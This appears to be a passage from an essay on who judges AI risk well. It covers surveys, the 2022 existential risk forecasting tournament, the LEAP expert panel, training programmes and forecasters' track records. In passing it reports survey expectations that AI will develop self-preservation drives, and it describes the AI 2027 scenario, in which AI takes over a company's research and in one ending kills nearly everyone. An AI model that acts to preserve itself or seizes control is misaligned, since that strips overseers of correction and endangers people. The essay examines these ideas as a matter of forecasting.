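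The concepts in Field's test may also belong to one school of thought. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and instrumental convergence spread largely through his circle and Bostrom's. Computer security experts, aviation safety engineers and researchers on biased algorithms could know a great deal about how AI causes harm and still fail this test. Field also found that 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, so at least 14% seem to have agreed with something close to instrumental convergence while knowing at most its name.

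Knowing a field's vocabulary is linked to believing its claims in both sound and unsound fields. People who can explain herd immunity probably worry more about measles outbreaks, because they understand how measles spreads. People who know the word "succussion", the vigorous shaking of a homeopathic remedy, probably have more faith in homeopathy, because the people who read about it tend to be believers. An outsider cannot tell from the correlation alone which case AI safety resembles.

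Field's way of recruiting may have created much of the link between knowledge and concern. Most of the seven or so safety researchers were on the list because they had been through the same fellowship as Field. The safety researchers were far more worried than everyone else and knew the vocabulary much better. If they scored two and a half points higher on the five-step familiarity scale, they alone could produce a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

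A single survey cannot show which of these explanations is right, because under each of them worried people would know more of the terms when surveyed. Asking 10,000 people instead of 111 would measure the link more precisely but not explain it. An experiment could be more informative. Researchers could take a few hundred machine-learning students who applied for a course on AI safety, admit half of them by lottery, and compare how worried the two groups are a year later. If learning raises concern, the students who took the course should be more worried than those who didn't. If the students were already worried when they applied and the course taught them only vocabulary, the two groups should be equally worried. Researchers should also test the students' knowledge of ideas from computer security, safety engineering and research on bias, to show whether concern goes with knowledge of AI's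 dangers in general or only with the terms of one community.

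## Tests of whether training and time in the field improve judgement

Surveys can show that researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more, but not whether they are right to. To find out who judges well, someone has to compare people's judgements with what happened afterwards. Psychologists have done this for many professions, with mixed results. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts who succeed, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his showing how experts go wrong. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years they found that they mostly agreed.

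In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein conclude that experience produces sound intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because there are usually warning signs before a burning building collapses and the commander soon learns whether a guess was right. A stock picker doesn't, because a share's price already reflects what the public knows. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as stock picking. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus since the 1990s that experts judge well only under conditions that researchers can specify.

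Training AI models comes closest to firefighting. An engineer who changes how a small model learns can often see the effect within hours and try again, hundreds of times a year. But full-size training runs take so long that even veterans have seen few of them.

Staff learn more slowly from a company's conduct. They find out within days whether a manager has answered a memo, but it may take years to learn whether the company keeps a safety promise when a rival is ahead. They can also learn the wrong lesson. If a company skips a test and nothing bad happens, its staff may conclude that the test was unnecessary when they were only lucky. Kahneman and Klein give an example of misleading feedback from the early 20th century, a doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so infected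 them.

People who forecast next year's AI get feedback once a year, which is enough to correct them if they write their predictions down. Nobody can practise estimating the risk of human extinction, because there is no feedback on those estimates.

One person may therefore be skilled at the first of these tasks and no better than a layperson at the last. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell which tasks the skill covers.

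### What short training programmes deliver

Many people enter AI safety through programmes that last a few weeks or months. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit in London, runs online courses in which small groups read about and discuss the subject, and thousands of people have taken one. ARENA, also in London, spends four to five weeks teaching about 30 people at a time to build and study language models. MATS, based in Berkeley, rejects most applicants. It pairs the newcomers it accepts with established researchers for ten to twelve weeks and then supports some of them for longer.

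In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, and 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Those 72 were 46% of the alumni. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the share of all alumni still working in it would be about 36%, and if they had all stayed it would be about 90%.

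Even 90% would not show how much the programme had contributed. MATS picks applicants who are already capable and keen to work on AI safety, and many of them would have found such work anyway. The survey asked alumni whether they would have published without the programme, and most of those who had published thought they might not have. But people are bad at judging what they would have done otherwise, and few will say that ten weeks of their time made no difference. ARENA's evaluations also rely heavily on what participants say about themselves in questionnaires at the start and end of the course.

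MATS could make a better comparison by using its own records to follow the last applicants it admitted and the first ones it turned down. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability and enthusiasm, so a difference in their later careers would mostly be due to the programme.

That comparison would measure whether people get hired or published, though, not whether they have good judgement. A researcher hired to run experiments on a model, for example, can be excellent at the job and still have poor judgement about what governments will do or how likely a catastrophe is. Reviewers check a paper's methods, not its author's forecasts. Employers and reviewers in a small field may also share the newcomer's assumptions, in which case a job offer is partly a reward for agreeing with them.

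Kahneman and Klein cite a review in which recruiters were also among the professionals who performed poorly despite their experience. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

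Newcomers on a ten-week course have time to run dozens of small experiments, each with a clear result, so they may become skilled at studying existing models. But they can learn only arguments and vocabulary about extinction in that time. A programme could test whether it improves judgement by asking the people it admitted and the people it narrowly rejected to make 50 dated forecasts about AI for the following year, and then publishing both groups' scores.

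### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to compare AI experts with skilled generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

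The two groups disagreed most about AI. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction (including a collapse to fewer than 5,000 people) by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts said 12% and the superforecasters about 2%.

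The superforecasters and the experts disagreed mostly about what very advanced AI would do, and less about whether it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

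Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will be able to embarrass them by proving them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

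The format may be partly responsible. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that they exchanged written notes with mostly anonymous teammates and often waited more than a week for a reply. One had wanted to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement.

Other readers of the announcement asked how representative the experts were. Only about 30 of them specialised in AI. About 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably not typical of their profession.

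The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Among both superforecasters and experts, high scorers gave lower estimates of the risk. This would support the superforecasters' view if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

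Waiting until 2100 will not settle the dispute either, unless AI causes human extinction by then. The superforecasters put the probability that humanity would avoid this at 99.62%, and the experts put it at 97%. If humanity does avoid it, the odds in the superforecasters' favour would rise by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 51% confidence in the superforecasters.

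### Checking the near-term forecasts

Organisers can grade short-term forecasts, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now reached their resolution dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in 2025, reports that both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

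| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

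The experts did better on all four. The four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. Together they therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio nearer to that of a single result, somewhere between two and four to one. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would have given about 65 to 1.

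The climate questions give another reason for caution. Forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured about 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster change than the generalists did. That made them less wrong about AI, but it may have come from specialists' ordinary enthusiasm for their own subject rather than better judgement.

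Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as expected if many individual errors cancel out.

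The most important result for AI risk is that people who forecast well up to 2025 were about as worried about the long-term dangers as people who forecast badly. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The best forecasters disagreed about extinction, so an outsider can't simply adopt their view. A connection could still appear when the next batch of questions comes due in 2030, since some of them concern slower developments.

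### What the expert panel expects

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters who regularly make forecasts about AI. The same people answer for years, so the institute can see who changes their mind and, in time, who was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that the panel's experts expected less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. It also found no systematic difference between the forecasts of different types of expert, such as computer scientists and economists.

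The panel has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked it about a set of hard programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert thought the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so luck could have played a part. The panel's forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

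Something similar happened with METR's time horizon, which measures the longest tasks an AI model can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the record was an hour and a half, experts and superforecasters expected it to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

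The experts' largest miss was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a white paper published in November 2025, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An American institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years means only about 6% a year, and the solution came within the first year. The forecast was not strictly wrong, since it covered any date up to 2040.

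Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panel members who answered both surveys raised their expectations of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did and ended up with nearly the same expectations. More than half of the experts now think AI will most likely be comparable to the technology of a century, such as electricity. Forecasters ought to revise their views like this when they get quick feedback, and the result fits Kahneman and Klein's account.

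The institute reports a median date for human-level AI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines human-level AI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in nearly every kind of desk work, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates assume that such a system will arrive this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

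Such details are easy to misreport. The institute had asked LEAP panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later describe AI progress, but its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, presented the answers as the probability of each outcome. Readers found the error, and the institute corrected the post and the report.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts in a later wave of the survey gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The two panels had different members, and the questions may have differed too, so the fall from 5% to 2% may not reflect a change in expert opinion. Still, four years of unexpectedly fast progress have not led to higher estimates of catastrophe. The MIT survey of people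 who work on AI risk produced much higher figures. Its lower threshold for a catastrophe explains some of the difference, but the choice of respondents must also explain part of it.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI programs now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions, and the institute has begun to publish estimates of catastrophic risk made by a group of AI models. But like the superforecasters, the programs built their record on questions whose answers are now known, such as who won an election. Alexander says nobody yet knows how far their skill carries over to other kinds of question.

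### Forecasters without conventional credentials

Some outsiders predicted AI progress better than official experts and prize-winning generalists, who underestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His own forecasts were mixed, and he published the weaker ones too, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

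Daniel Kokotajlo, who came to AI from philosophy and refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, is the best-known of the outsiders. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million or more, American limits on chip exports and models that reason in steps. He also got things wrong, such as when AI would match skilled players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He expected this in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was playing at a high human level by November 2022.

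In April 2025 Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, with Alexander among its five authors. The scenario follows a fictional company month by month as its AI takes over its research, and in one of the two endings AI kills nearly everyone. Many readers thought the pace absurd. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. That range comes from the project's own assessment, so someone with no stake in the result should repeat it.

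The scenario's main early milestone is an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, forecast for March 2027. At 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, that AI would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. The scenario's forecast of how much the largest AI company would earn was too low. The forecast was a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

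*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely. Their median forecasts were later, because they thought long delays were more plausible than equally large speedups. It is therefore too harsh to treat every month in the scenario as a firm prediction, and any praise for its pace should take into account that the authors expected events to happen later.

Kokotajlo may just have been lucky. If 200 people publish detailed forecasts of AI and each has a 5% chance of being roughly right by accident, about ten of them will be. A second success is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if it were independent of the first, because anyone who always expects rapid progress will do well in every year of rapid progress. With independent forecasts, only one person in 400 would succeed twice by accident. The best evidence of Kokotajlo's skill is his more specific claims, such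 as the export limits, which didn't follow from general enthusiasm about AI.

His record also covers only his forecasts about capabilities, money and government policy. Events haven't tested the ending in which AI kills people, and in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy about the near future did not predict their views on extinction. His record is therefore a good reason to consult him about what AI will be able to do next year, but a much weaker reason to adopt his estimate of the danger. A commenter on the tournament's announcement observed that several forecasters with outstanding recent records put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. Their records have the same limitation, and the commenter admitted that they were a handful of people from the same circles.

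Famous people with excellent credentials have done no better. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September and counted four as misses, one each from Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Hinton's was his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. He understood neural networks as well as anyone, but reading scans is only one part of a radiologist's work, and he had never done the rest. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how accurate such people are on average, but Hinton's is a fair example of fractionated expertise.

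The website's harsh verdict on company leaders can be reconciled with Todd's mild one. Todd advises assuming that whatever the leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18. If so, they often predicted the right developments but expected them too soon, and a website that marks predictions by their deadlines would count those as failures. If Todd is right, the people with the largest financial interest in promoting AI were closer to the truth than the disinterested superforecasters, so a listener who ignored them because of their shares would have been worse informed.

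### Does time in the field make people more accurate?

The best-known evidence on experience and accuracy comes from politics. Over many years Philip Tetlock, now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, collected long-term forecasts from people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs for a living. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock reported that years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and that better-known experts gave less reliable probabilities.

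In medicine, where feedback is better, long experience has sometimes been associated with worse performance. In 2005, Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. In just over half, doctors who had practised longer did worse on every measure. Some had not kept up with changes in treatment since they trained. The studies mostly measured whether doctors knew and followed current recommendations, so they don't show that patients should prefer inexperienced surgeons.

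Published comparisons provide less evidence about AI. The tournament's follow-up compared superforecasters, experts and members of the public, but didn't compare newcomers with veterans. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers with more years in their field were slightly less worried, but their survey couldn't show who was right. The institute could learn more from LEAP, which has dated forecasts from several hundred people whose careers are publicly documented. It would need to compare people who answered the same questions, and to separate years in AI from years at a frontier company.

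A study of whether experience in the field improves judgement would probably find that it helps more on some questions than on others. Years of training models should help a person predict what the next model will do, because the work provides feedback, but there is little reason to expect that experience to improve a forecast of how China would respond to a pause in AI development.

### What a few months inside a company can establish

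An employee can establish that something happened after only a short time in the job. Someone who reads an internal test report on their first day can describe it as accurately as a colleague who has been there for ten years, and a new employee can learn from a single meeting that managers knew about a problem. Within a few months, they can also learn over lunch what colleagues say they are afraid of.

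It takes much longer to establish that something doesn't happen than that it does. Suppose a company overrules a safety warning in one month out of ten, and all its staff hear about it. Somebody who stays four months, as Coxon did at Anthropic, has a 34% chance of being there for at least one such month. For somebody who stays 32 months, the chance is 97%. Now suppose a listener thinks an employer is equally likely to be this company or one that never overrules warnings. If an employee saw nothing wrong in four months, the listener's confidence that the company never overrules warnings should rise only from 50% to 60%. After 32 clean months, it should rise to about 97%. Most staff hear about only some of what goes on, so the real figures would be lower.

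A newcomer also can't tell what is normal. Someone who has seen only one release may see a crisis in an argument about delaying a release that a veteran of ten would consider routine. But the veteran may be wrong, having got used to something that should cause alarm.

People who find a company's behaviour intolerable tend to leave, so those who stay a long time are not a random sample. If a veteran says the company has always acted responsibly, part of the explanation may be that colleagues who disagreed no longer work there.

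Experience can also mislead when the pace of a field changes. In early 2025 Todd knew that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but not whether this would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, and they came out too slow. A newcomer who didn't know about the slower years would have extended the recent trend and done better. But if progress had fallen back to its earlier pace, the newcomer would have been badly wrong and experienced forecasters would have been more accurate.
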